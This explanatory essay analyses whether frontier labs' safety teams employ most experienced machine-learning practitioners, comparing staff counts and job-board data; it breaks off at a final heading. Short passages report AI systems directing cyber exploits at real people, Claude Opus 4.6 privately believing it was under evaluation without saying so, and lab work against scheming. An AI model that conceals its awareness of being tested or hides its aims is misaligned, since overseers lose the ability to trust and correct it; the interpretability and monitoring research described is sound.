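# Frontier lab safety teams as the main destination for experienced machine-learning practitioners

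## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because they act against their developers' intentions or because people misuse them. Its technical staff work either at frontier labs or at outside organisations. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI sometimes included. Outside organisations include nonprofits, public institutes, university groups and small safety companies.

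Organisations outside the frontier labs report that experienced machine-learning people are hard to find. One example is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests new models and studies their risks. Its founder, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that the main bottleneck was talent, not money. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the interview, reports that METR had 35 staff, wanted to be many times larger and could raise the money to grow, but was short of people even with salaries of up to $503,000. Independent AI auditing barely exists as a job yet, but bills in Massachusetts and in Congress would send independent auditors into the largest AI companies. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that some people who want such a system doubt that there are enough qualified staff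 to run it.

The labs, meanwhile, staff whole teams for safety work. This suggests that the experienced people who care about safety do exist and took jobs at the labs.

If the claim is right, a nonprofit's thin applicant pool is a poor guide to how many capable people want to do safety work, and the nonprofit's problem is mostly competition from richer employers. If it is wrong, most experienced practitioners are at neither nonprofits nor lab safety teams. They are still doing ordinary machine learning, and someone would have to persuade them to switch.

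The labs' own recruiting makes the claim a little harder to assess. An Anthropic engineer was already appealing for recruits in 2021, in a post titled *AI safety needs great engineers*, and the company was still appealing for machine-learning experts in 2025. An employer that has hired most of the supply can still want more, but labs would also make these appeals if the supply were small everywhere.

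### What the lab teams do

Lab safety teams come in three main kinds: alignment, interpretability and safeguards.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and the daily work is mostly experimental machine learning. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for people who want to build and run experiments that help the company understand and steer powerful systems. Some of the team's researchers develop the methods and datasets that train Claude, Anthropic's model, to be helpful, honest and harmless. Others test whether it stays that way in a broad range of circumstances. For example, the team's web page, *Alignment*, includes a report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use.

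Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. Anthropic's team spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work that can help with safety now or within about 18 months. Part of this work is investigating incidents in which AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and computers, to try to establish what the model was "thinking" at the time.

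One of its tools gives a sense of the skills involved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, in English. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry real information about the snapshot, but nothing in the training explicitly rewards a faithful or readable description. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases, which the researchers also checked by other methods, where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

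*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Smith and seven colleagues in December 2025, describes a similar turn by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well.

Safeguards work is engineering that detects or prevents misuse and harmful behaviour in models already in public use. At Anthropic, its core is a set of classifiers, which are versions of Claude that detect particular kinds of violation during a conversation. When a classifier flags something, the company can steer or stop the reply, or investigate the account. This work takes skilled engineers because, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains, the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using much computing power or interfering with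 harmless requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company's threat intelligence staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The case studies cover seven areas of harm, from cyberattacks and scams to biological misuse.

Not everyone on these teams is an experienced machine-learning practitioner. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement and product as well as engineers, so counting the whole team would overstate how much machine-learning talent the lab has taken. It is also unclear which teams to count. Anthropic's *Research* page lists Alignment and Interpretability alongside a Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find out what they can do, and a Societal Impacts team. A count of safety staff could reasonably include or exclude the last two. The Alignment team also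 works on Claude's persona, which a sceptic might call product development.

The division of labour inside the labs directly affects where experienced engineers end up. In late 2025, MATS Research, an organisation that runs fellowships (paid training placements of a few months) for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees distinguished safety research at the labs from implementation, which means getting a safety idea to work in a production system without making the model worse at coding or at following instructions. Implementation requires senior software engineers, and the labs fill those jobs largely by transferring engineers they already employ. These transfers usually involve no public application.

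### The outside organisations

The outside employers vary widely. The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of one branch of the field, gives a fair idea of the technical ones. It includes people from METR; the research groups Apollo Research, FAR AI and EleutherAI; and university groups at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, alongside researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The small companies include Goodfire, where *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same sort of question that the labs' interpretability teams work on. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-known public institute. AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, is closer to policy.

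MATS Research also counts funders and think tanks as part of the field. These organizations compete for some of the same people, but much less for machine-learning engineers. They matter mainly because counting their policy analysts alongside engineers will make the labs look like a smaller destination for engineers than they are.

### Three readings of "main destination"

"Most experienced people go to the labs" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

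The claim can mean that more than half of the experienced practitioners now doing safety work are at frontier labs. Checking this requires headcounts by employer, with some indication of seniority. Team sizes alone aren't enough, because the biggest teams could be made up of recent graduates.

The claim can also be about flow: whether more than half of the experienced people who enter safety work in a given year go to labs. The best evidence would be dated career records that include internal transfers. Job advertisements are weaker evidence because an employer may advertise a job without filling it. Records of where fellows go next provide a lot of information about newcomers, but many of these newcomers are too junior to count as experienced.

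Measuring flow requires deciding who counts as entering the field. Bilal Chughtai, the second author of the interpretability survey, was at Apollo Research when it came out in January 2025, and by December was a co-author of the Google DeepMind team's post. If Chughtai changed employers, the move added one to the labs' stock but nothing to the flow into safety, because Chughtai was already in the field. Short placements are harder to classify. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic Residency, which pays people who already lead technical work to do research at the company for six weeks to six months. A resident who stays on has clearly entered the field, but one who returns to an old job after six weeks probably hasn't.

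On the last reading, the claim is that most experienced practitioners with offers from both a lab and an outside organisation would take the lab's. The best evidence would be the choices of people who held both offers, but such evidence is rare. Surveys help somewhat. Pay gaps help less, because they show what might attract someone but not whether it did. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) describes academics who decided against the labs while the labs were drawing professors and students out of universities. This shows that the preference isn't universal, but not how common it is, since people who publish their reasons for staying away are not a random sample.

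The claim can easily be true on one reading and false on another. In a hypothetical field of 100 experienced people, 60 work at labs. Twenty more arrive this year, and eight of them go to labs. Most of the flow now goes to outside organisations, but labs still have 68 of the 120 people, or 57% of the stock. Anyone who looked only at the stock would miss the change for years.

Flow can also differ from preference. An organisation with 35 staff can offer few posts a year, so most newcomers might end up at labs even if they would rather have joined METR. Conversely, some of the larger employers in the MATS interviews had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits. Someone who wanted a lab job and met one of those limits may well be working at a nonprofit now.

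Even if the stock claim is true, it doesn't show that the labs caused the shortage outside, as the original explanation holds. They caused it only if some of their staff would otherwise have applied to a nonprofit. That's plausible for an alignment researcher who has wanted to work on safety since graduate school, but much less so for a software engineer who moved from a product team to Safeguards within the same company. That engineer adds to the labs' share of experienced safety staff, but may never have been available to METR at any salary.

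### Who counts as experienced

A workable definition of an experienced practitioner is someone with roughly five or more years of professional machine-learning research or engineering. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the people who compile hiring figures use different ones.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a widely used job board, sorts vacancies by years of experience. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* defines junior as one to four years and mid-career as five to nine. An engineer with six years' experience therefore meets the five-year rule for "experienced" but counts as mid-career on the job board. Someone who looks only at the board's senior category will miss a large part of the experienced group.

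AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) judges seniority mostly by job title. A role is open to early-career applicants if its title includes a word like "intern" or "junior", or if its description gives a minimum of two years' experience or less. A role is senior if its title is, for example, Director or Principal. Chief of Staff also counts as senior, although a chief of staff need not know any machine learning. Only 11 of the 69 roles gave an explicit minimum, and the median of those was four years, just under the five-year line.

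The employers in the MATS interviews used "senior researcher" in yet another sense, to mean someone who can set a research agenda, work with little supervision and mentor juniors. Years in industry don't reliably show that a person can do these things. Someone could spend a decade building recommendation systems and still need close guidance on a safety project, while a researcher three years out of a doctorate might not. So when hiring managers complain that senior people are scarce, they may partly mean people with experience in safety research, and recruiting from ordinary industry wouldn't fix that shortage quickly.

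### How labs drop out of the figures

Most statistics on safety careers come from outside the labs, and they can omit lab staff, undercount them or report them separately.

With omission, the data leave out the labs entirely. The clearest example is a nonprofit's application figures, which cover only the people who applied there. They exclude someone who went straight to Anthropic or an engineer who moved to a safety team within Google. The figures can show that the nonprofit has a shortage, but they can't show on their own whether the missing people are at labs or outside the field altogether.

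Undercounting is harder to spot because the labs still appear in the data, but at less than their true size. 80,000 Hours found that nonprofit jobs were the most common kind on its job board, and warned that this might reflect its own position as a nonprofit working closely with other nonprofits. It also hears from employers who would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience for roles they may never advertise. Headcounts have a similar weakness. A 2025 count of the field found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety, but its figures for the labs were partly guesses based on published research.

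Such an error can reverse which group appears to be the majority. Suppose that 60 of 100 experienced safety staff work at labs, and that a compiler finds everyone outside the labs but only half of the lab staff. The list would show 30 people at labs and 40 elsewhere, putting the labs' share at 43% instead of 60%, even though every name on the list is correct.

Separate reporting is the most innocent of the three. AIS Hiring Snapshot bases its headline figures on eight safety organisations and lists Anthropic's vacancies separately, on the grounds that most of them aren't safety jobs. That is sensible, since including a large company's sales and infrastructure posts would obscure the other figures. But the main total then also excludes the lab's actual safety vacancies, so anyone who quotes it as a picture of the whole field unintentionally leaves the labs out.

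## Headcounts of safety staff, with and without the labs

Counting safety staff could in principle settle the stock reading of the claim, but outsiders have to guess how many the labs employ. The labs' estimated share ranges from 15% to more than 60%, depending on that guess and on who else is counted.

### The 2025 field count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, updates the same author's 2022 count. The author built a spreadsheet of the organisations known to do technical safety work, with the year each one started and an estimate of its full-time equivalents (FTEs). Each estimate was "an intuitive guess" based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn, what it had produced and who was associated with it.

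The post's total was about 600 technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), up from about 300 in 2022. A second spreadsheet, for policy, governance and advocacy, had another 500, up from 100. An earlier edition of the post gave 620 active technical FTEs but listed Apart Research twice. The corrected edition has 604, which is the figure used in the calculations below.

Four of the rows are frontier labs: Anthropic with 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind with 30, OpenAI with 15 and Meta with 5. xAI has no row. Together, the four labs have 90 FTEs, or 15% of the total. If these numbers are right, the stock claim is almost certainly false, because about six in seven technical safety staff work elsewhere.

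But some of the other rows make the lab numbers hard to believe. METR has 31 FTEs in the spreadsheet, one more than Google DeepMind. Goodfire, a start-up founded in 2024, has 29, nearly twice as many as OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50, more than Anthropic.

One reader of the post was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers, and asked where the numbers came from. The author replied that one approach had been to estimate staff numbers from the labs' research agendas and outputs. The count included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The author added that the figures could be too low because both companies had been growing rapidly. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had 40 or more people, a correction that on its own would raise the labs' share only from 15% to 16%.

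The full-time rule could matter more. The author conceded that a lab might have many staff who work on safety some of the time. If 100 engineers each spent a fifth of their week on it, they would add up to 20 FTEs, half the total in Anthropic's row, but the spreadsheet would include none of them. Estimating headcount from research output also works badly for safeguards, because an engineer who spends a year making a classifier cheaper to run may never appear on a paper.

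One reader questioned the whole list, pointing out that the author's revisions always raised the count. The 2022 post put the number of technical researchers in the field in 2016 at fewer than 50, and the 2025 post put it at more than 100. If the author keeps finding people who had been there for years, there are presumably more to find. The reader estimated that the current list might be short by 50–100%.

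The author gave two reasons for the revisions. The new list includes more organisations, which is more or less the reader's point, and the method changed. The 2022 post assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size, while the 2025 post counts each organisation at its current size from the year it began. The change of method explains a good deal of the revision. Google DeepMind and OpenAI contribute 45 people to the new total for 2016, but the old method, applied to the same two rows, would give about 14. The jump in the 2016 figure is therefore weaker evidence of missing people than it appears, and 50–100% is probably somewhat high. The direction still seems right, since a list made by searching for organisations will miss some of them, as well as researchers whose university department or employer doesn't describe its work as AI safety.

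### Why the growth rate says little about the labs

The post estimates that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. This figure is less reliable than the total because the spreadsheet has only one staff number per organisation, and the growth curve uses it for every year since the organisation began. The curve therefore counts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010. A reader who was around in 2015 objected that the curve showed about 50 people that year, when there were at most 30. The author agreed and gave Google DeepMind's row as an example.

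The same assumption hides any growth inside the labs. The curve adds all 40 of Anthropic's people in 2021 and never changes that number. Over the next four years, the only lab staff it adds are Meta's five. In effect, the 21% measures how quickly people start new organisations, most of which are not frontier labs. Anyone who used the curve to test the flow reading, which concerns where newcomers go, would conclude entirely because of the method that hardly anyone had joined a lab safety team since 2021.

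The total rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or about 26% a year, although some of that growth comes from a longer list of organisations. One reader estimated that the number of people working on capabilities (making models more powerful) was growing by 30–40% a year. If the labs' safety teams grew at a similar rate, a guess about their size would be badly out of date within a year or two.

### What the labs report about themselves

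The labs could clear up the uncertainty about their safety headcounts, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked them to. The survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2025) asked each company to list the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, say whether each team did immediate product safety or longer-term research, and give its approximate number of researchers and research engineers, counting each person once. Full answers would have resolved most of the uncertainty, but not every company gave them.

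OpenAI and Anthropic described their safety teams but gave no headcounts. They did the same in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), as did Meta. Neither edition of the index has a headcount for Google DeepMind.

Z.ai, a Chinese company, was the only developer that gave numbers, and its answers show how much a headcount depends on which teams a company counts. It reported 20 to 30 people in late 2025 and "10+" in mid-2026. The first answer covered three teams, including one for post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves). The second covered only a Safety Center that works on jailbreak prevention, classifiers and similar product safety, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean that Z.ai cut its safety staff.

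OpenAI gave no headcount in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which closed within a few months of the field count, but it named seven subteams and projects. They ranged from mechanistic interpretability to work against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Fifteen FTEs would be about two people for each. Some of these projects may share staff, but 15 still looks too low.

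OpenAI's safety staff will probably become harder to count from outside. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the company merged safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Someone who counts by team name could get very different totals for June and August even if no one changed jobs.

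Publication counts are another way to compare the labs. The Future of Life Institute keeps a list of each company's technical research relevant to extreme risks. Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog AI Lab Watch began the list, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. Since 2023, Anthropic has published 46 such works, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and xAI none.

These publication counts are a weak check on the spreadsheet's headcounts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published nine works in 2025, yet the spreadsheet lists twice as many people at Google DeepMind. But the number of papers is a poor proxy for the number of people, because author counts vary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had eight authors, and another paper might have two or forty. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 essay that measures the safety share of each company's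 publications, opens with its author's warning that the connection between this measure and the thing of interest is dubious.

Counting authors would be better than counting papers, but the count would need many corrections. The same researcher may appear on five papers in a year. Some authors on lab papers are fellows or university collaborators who never worked at the lab, and others have since left. Even a careful count would give only a minimum for the research teams and miss most safeguards engineers.

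### Olson's count of four labs

A much larger number for the labs comes from a Bloomberg column written to show how few safety staff they have. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (18 March), Olson (2026) argues that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and calls the figures behind this a rough estimate.

According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Mentat points out that the count's main weakness is that it doesn't define "safety". Alignment research, red-teaming, policy and trust-and-safety work (handling abusive users and content, for example) are different jobs, and only some need machine-learning skills.

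Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, though it isn't clear that Olson is the source of either number. If both numbers come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 safety staff combined.

OpenAI alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the whole difference between the field count and Olson's. The field count has 15 people at OpenAI and Olson's has about 200, which is 13 times as many. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, the field count has 70 and Olson's has about 170, or 2.4 times as many. Rapid growth and a somewhat broader definition could explain a gap of that size.

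The publication figures suggest that many of OpenAI's 200 aren't safety researchers as the field count defines them. OpenAI published 28 works, about one for every seven people, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind together published 86, about one for every two. OpenAI may publish less of what it does, but the gap would also fit a count that included many people in product safety or policy, so it would be a mistake to treat all 373 as technical safety staff.

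### Putting the two counts together

The simplest way to combine the counts is to use Olson's for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the spreadsheet's for everyone else. The spreadsheet has 604 people, 85 of them at those three labs. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373 gives a field of 892. Adding the spreadsheet's five people at Meta, which Olson didn't count, brings the labs' total to 378, or 42% of the field. Starting from the earlier edition's 620 gives a field of 908 and also puts 42% of it at the labs.

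Changing only the lab numbers nearly triples the labs' share and increases the field's total headcount by 48%, just below the 50–100% range that the reader suggested for the list's undercount. Undercounting at three companies could explain a gap of about that size, even if the list missed no nonprofits.

The 42% is still a rough figure because it combines a September 2025 list of technical researchers with a March 2026 count of undefined "safety" staff. Each row of the table after the first shows the result of changing one assumption in that calculation.

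| Assumption | Labs | Outside | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 field count as it stands | 90 | 514 | 15% |
| Olson's 373 in place of three lab rows | 378 | 514 | 42% |
| Outside staff grow for six months at 21% a year | 378 | 565 | 40% |
| Outside staff are 50% more numerous than listed | 378 | 771 | 33% |
| Outside staff are twice as numerous as listed | 378 | 1,028 | 27% |
| Only half of the 373 do technical safety work | 192 | 514 | 27% |
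| The 373 include policy staff, so outside policy staff count too | 378 | 994 | 28% |
| The four labs have 50% more safety staff than the 373 | 565 | 514 | 52% |

The difference in dates matters very little, because six months of growth outside the labs lowers the labs' share by only two percentage points.

The definition of safety staff matters much more. If half of the 373 work in policy, enforcement or other non-technical jobs, the share falls to 27%. Keeping all 373 and adding policy staff outside the labs also gives a share close to 27%. The second spreadsheet lists about 500 policy staff, only 20 of them at labs (ten each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Counting the labs' policy staff but leaving out everyone else's would be unfair, and the 42% figure may be based on such a count.

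The labs' share would also be lower if the field count missed people outside the labs. Its figure of 31 for METR in 2025 fits well with the 35 staff METR had in the summer of 2026, but an organisation of that size with a public team page is easy to count. Any missing people are more likely to be in organisations the author never found, or in ordinary university departments.

The labs have more than half the total only in the last row. To get there they would need more than 514 people, so Olson's tally would have to be about 136 too low. That is possible, because Olson counted only full-time staff and so left out engineers who split their time. According to Mentat, OpenAI was also planning to nearly double its total workforce in 2026, so a count from March may already be too low. But the outside organisations have presumably grown too, and if both counts are too low by the same proportion,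 the labs' share stays at 42%.

Labs probably employ between a quarter and a half of all technical safety staff, based on the available numbers. They are by far the largest employers in the field, but most safety staff seem to work elsewhere.

### Labs against nonprofits alone

The 514 people counted outside the labs work for very different kinds of employers. Sorting the spreadsheet's rows by type gives roughly 254 people at nonprofits, 136 in university groups, 73 at small companies and 51 at public institutes. A few groups are hard to classify, but moving them would not change these numbers much.

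The complaint about missing applicants comes mainly from nonprofits, and the labs look much bigger when compared with nonprofits alone. They have 26% of the combined staff by the field count's own numbers and 60% by Olson's. Some of the 254 nonprofit staff train other people instead of doing research, including 20 at MATS and 30 at Apart Research, which runs hackathons. Without those two organizations, the labs' share by Olson's numbers is 65%.

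There is a decent argument for leaving out the universities. A university group consists largely of doctoral students and rarely has a job to offer an engineer with eight years in industry. METR is much more likely to lose such a candidate to Anthropic than to a professor's lab at MIT. Public institutes are harder to exclude. The AI Security Institute hires people to test models, as METR does, so it competes for the same candidates. So do small companies such as Goodfire. With nonprofits and small companies included, the labs have 54% of safety staff.

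These figures describe the competition that nonprofits face and shouldn't be quoted as the labs' share of the field. They also depend heavily on a category that Olson doesn't define. If only half of the 373 do technical work, the labs' share against nonprofits alone drops from 60% to 43%.

### How many of these people are experienced

The claim is about experienced practitioners, but none of these counts measures experience. The spreadsheet lists each organisation's name, dates, research category and FTEs. The Future of Life Institute asks companies how many technical staff they have, but not how long those staff have been working. Olson's total, as Mentat reports it, is not broken down by seniority.

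With 378 people at labs and 514 outside, labs have most of the experienced safety staff if lab staff are at least 1.36 times as likely as outside staff to be experienced (514 divided by 378). For example, if half of lab safety staff and a third of outside staff had five years of professional machine-learning work, labs would have 189 experienced people and outside organisations would have 171. Labs would then have 52% of the experienced staff, with only 42% of the total.

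A ratio of 1.36 is not hard to reach. The outside total counts 136 people in university groups, including a student team at Harvard, and few doctoral students meet the five-year standard. If none of the 136 met it, leaving them out would put 378 people on each side, and even a slightly higher share of experienced staff would give the labs a majority. The professors who run these groups do meet the standard, but there are few of them. The labs also fill many of their implementation jobs with senior engineers from elsewhere in the company, which raises their share of experienced staff.

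The 373 is again the weak point, because a policy specialist with 20 years' experience is not an experienced machine-learning practitioner. If half of Olson's total is staff of this kind, the required ratio rises from 1.36 to about 2.7. With the field count's original 90, it would be 5.7, which is very hard to believe. So the stock claim could well be true of experienced people, even though it is probably false of safety staff in general. But this depends on an assumption about seniority, which nobody has measured.

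Olson's count is also relevant to the shortage because it shows about 28 people doing other work at the four labs for every one working on safety. Many of them are in sales, operations and other jobs with no machine learning. But if just one in ten is an experienced practitioner, and half of the safety staff are, the labs have more than 1,000 experienced people outside their safety teams and fewer than 200 on them. Even within these companies, most of the experienced people a nonprofit might want would then be doing ordinary machine learning. The safety teams may well have hired a large part of the experienced people who already wanted to do this work, but only a small part of those who could do it.

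## What job advertisements show

Job advertisements are one of the few public signs of new hiring in AI safety, which headcounts of current staff don't measure. They show which employers were trying to hire and for what kind of work. The largest collection covers three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Frontier labs account for 18% of all its AI safety and security postings, and 31% of those closest to machine-learning research engineering. Both figures are well below half, although labs may hire more people per advertisement than other employers do.

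### Three years of postings on one job board

Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board carried 3,654 AI safety and security postings from 540 organisations. Each posting has one or more skill tags, such as research, policy or information security. An analyst got the data from the board's manager to find out which skills the field needs, and sorted many of the postings by type of employer.

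The lab group consists of all 645 postings at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 253 of them are Anthropic's. The analyst identified academic postings by words like "university" and "college" in employers' names. The public institutions are governments and bodies such as the European Commission, but 215 of their 386 postings came from the UK's AI Security Institute. The analyst picked out the 53 nonprofits with some help from Claude.

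| Employer | All postings | Both research and software engineering | Share of the group's own postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 645 | 111 | 17% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 43 | 10% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 60 | 16% |
| Academia | 229 | 23 | 10% |
| Unclassified | 1,954 | 125 | 6% |
| Total | 3,654 | 362 | 10% |

More than half the postings are in none of the four groups, and this affects some groups much more than others. The lab group is a list of named companies, so it should be complete. The nonprofit group includes only organisations the analyst recognised as nonprofits, and the analyst had never heard of most of the 540 organisations. Labs lead nonprofits by 645 postings to 440, but nonprofits would be ahead if 206 of the unclassified postings, about one in ten, were theirs.

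The board has no machine-learning tag, so the closest match to a machine-learning research engineer is a posting tagged with both research and software engineering. The six labs have 111 of these 362 postings, or 31%. Leaving out the 125 unclassified postings raises the labs' share to 47%, but 31% is the better figure because none of those postings can be at the six labs and their employers also compete for engineers. Some of those employers may be other companies that train large models, so a wider definition of "lab" could raise the 31% a little.

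The labs' lead over nonprofits is much more secure for this kind of job, because nonprofits would need 69 of the 125 unclassified postings, or 55%, to overtake them. The AI Security Institute advertised 45 jobs of this kind, more than all 53 nonprofits together. Over three years, the board carried about three of these jobs a month at labs and about one a month at nonprofits on the analyst's list.

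### Many of the lab jobs are in information security

Information security was the labs' most common tag, appearing on 314 of their 645 postings (48.7%), compared with 18.7% of postings on the whole board. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what the field knows about its hiring needs, finds this unsurprising because security at the labs still needs so much work. Protecting a powerful model from theft helps safety, but it takes different skills from alignment, interpretability or safeguards work, and few machine-learning researchers could do it.

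The overlaps between tags can be used to estimate roughly how many lab postings were for other technical people. The research tag was on 239 postings and the software-engineering tag on 253. Since 111 had both, 381 had at least one. Between 129 and 181 of those also had the information-security tag, depending on how many had all three. That leaves 200 to 252 postings for researchers and software engineers outside information security, or 31–39% of the lab postings. Over three years, this is only six or seven a month across six companies. Excluding information-security postings could also reduce the labs' 111 research-engineering postings to as few as 59, though some of the other employers' postings would drop out as well.

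### How the board selects lab jobs

These numbers also depend on what the board's staff choose to list. 80,000 Hours includes only publicly advertised jobs that it considers promising, and its staff normally spend less than a minute on a job if they already know the organisation and the type of role. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it lists only safety, policy and security jobs, which is useful here because the count leaves out the labs' many sales and product vacancies. But the board may miss good jobs at larger organisations, such as these labs, because they have too many vacancies for its staff to review.

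The staff's opinion of the labs also affects which jobs the board lists. 80,000 Hours now recommends almost no jobs at OpenAI because of concerns about the company's safety record. After damaging news stories about OpenAI in 2024, the board's manager said the board had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year. Part of that fall may reflect the board's own rule rather than OpenAI's hiring. The rule would also raise the information-security share of lab postings, since it keeps those jobs and removes others.

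Some critics think the board still lists too many lab jobs. One estimated a 60% chance that an OpenAI alignment advertisement was really for capabilities work, with a token mention of alignment. The manager replied that the team's description gave important context, and that the board's staff already leave out some OpenAI jobs because they aren't confident that those jobs focus on safety. Nobody can settle this from the text of an advertisement. The labs' 31% is too high if the critics are right about many such jobs, but too low if the staff are missing many vacancies at large companies. The second error is probably bigger, given how little time the staff have for each job.

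### Why 80,000 Hours found more nonprofit jobs

The board's own figures from March 2025 seem to contradict the labs' lead. They show that nonprofit jobs were the most common kind throughout 2023 and 2024, except for a short period in early 2024 when company and government jobs overtook them.

The unclassified postings are probably the main reason for the difference. 80,000 Hours compared nonprofits with all companies, a much broader group than the six labs, and nonprofits still came first, so the board must have carried many nonprofit postings that aren't among the analyst's 53. It would be enough if one in ten of the unclassified postings came from nonprofits.

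Dates may also explain some of the difference. The board posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, or about 2,000 over the two years. If both datasets cover roughly the same kinds of job, a little under half of the 3,654 postings appeared after the end of 2024. Both sets of figures could therefore be right if labs overtook nonprofits in 2025.

80,000 Hours said that nonprofits' lead might reflect its own closeness to other nonprofits, but that the lead could also be real. The organization works on AI risk partly because companies and governments may not do enough about the problem by themselves. If they don't, nonprofits will naturally offer more of the good jobs.

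More recent listings put the three main labs well ahead of any single outside organisation. In late 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 95 open jobs at the labs, with 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It listed 57 at outside organisations, with 17 at FAR AI, 15 at the Berkeley research centre Constellation, 11 at Apollo Research, nine at the forecasting group Epoch AI and five at the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research. The outside total is incomplete because the board shows no number for METR or the AI Security Institute. Both totals cover all kinds of work, including policy and security jobs at the labs.

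### How senior the advertised jobs are

The claim under test is about experienced people, and the advertisements give two quite different impressions of how much employers want them.

In the March 2025 figures, junior and mid-career jobs made up most of the AI-related postings and had grown the most. Under the five-year rule, the mid-career jobs were open to experienced practitioners. Senior postings were rarer, though slightly more common in 2024 than in early 2023, and 80,000 Hours cautions that such jobs may often go unadvertised. The figures don't separate labs from nonprofits, so they can't show which wanted more experience.

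In the AIS Hiring Snapshot of 17 June 2026, by contrast, 46% of vacancies (about 32 of 69) had explicitly senior titles and only 6% (about four) were open to people early in their careers. The other titles did not indicate level. The vacancies were taken directly from eight organisations' hiring systems.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "senior". AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) counts a job as senior if its title includes a word such as "senior", "staff", "manager", "lead" or "founding". A "Senior Research Engineer" job that requires four years' experience would be senior in the snapshot but junior on the 80,000 Hours board.

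A senior title doesn't mean that the job is technical. The analysis of 3,654 postings included 349 leadership jobs, with titles such as Chief, Head or Director. Only 8.6% of them had the research tag and 2.9% the software-engineering tag, while 52% had the management tag. "Staff" and "principal" engineers do have technical jobs, but the snapshot's 46% doesn't separate them from the rest, so the number of vacancies for experienced machine-learning people is probably well below 32. However, a plain "Research Engineer" title counts as unspecified even if the employer wants eight years' experience.

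The sample is also narrow. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that Goodfire had 24 of the 69 vacancies, the Center for AI Safety 15 and Apollo Research 12, so three employers account for nearly three-quarters of them. Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research are missing because their job pages have no feed that a program can read. METR has only three vacancies in the sample, though its founder was describing a serious shortage of staff at about the same time, so an employer can advertise far fewer jobs than it wants to fill.

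The snapshot includes only one lab, Anthropic, as a separate comparison. Anthropic's share of early-career jobs was nearly the same as that of the eight organisations, which the snapshot's compiler takes as a sign that entry-level jobs are scarce across the field. This is weak evidence about lab safety teams, because a shortage of junior sales jobs would lower Anthropic's figure just as much as a shortage of junior alignment jobs.

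### What the labs advertise on their own pages

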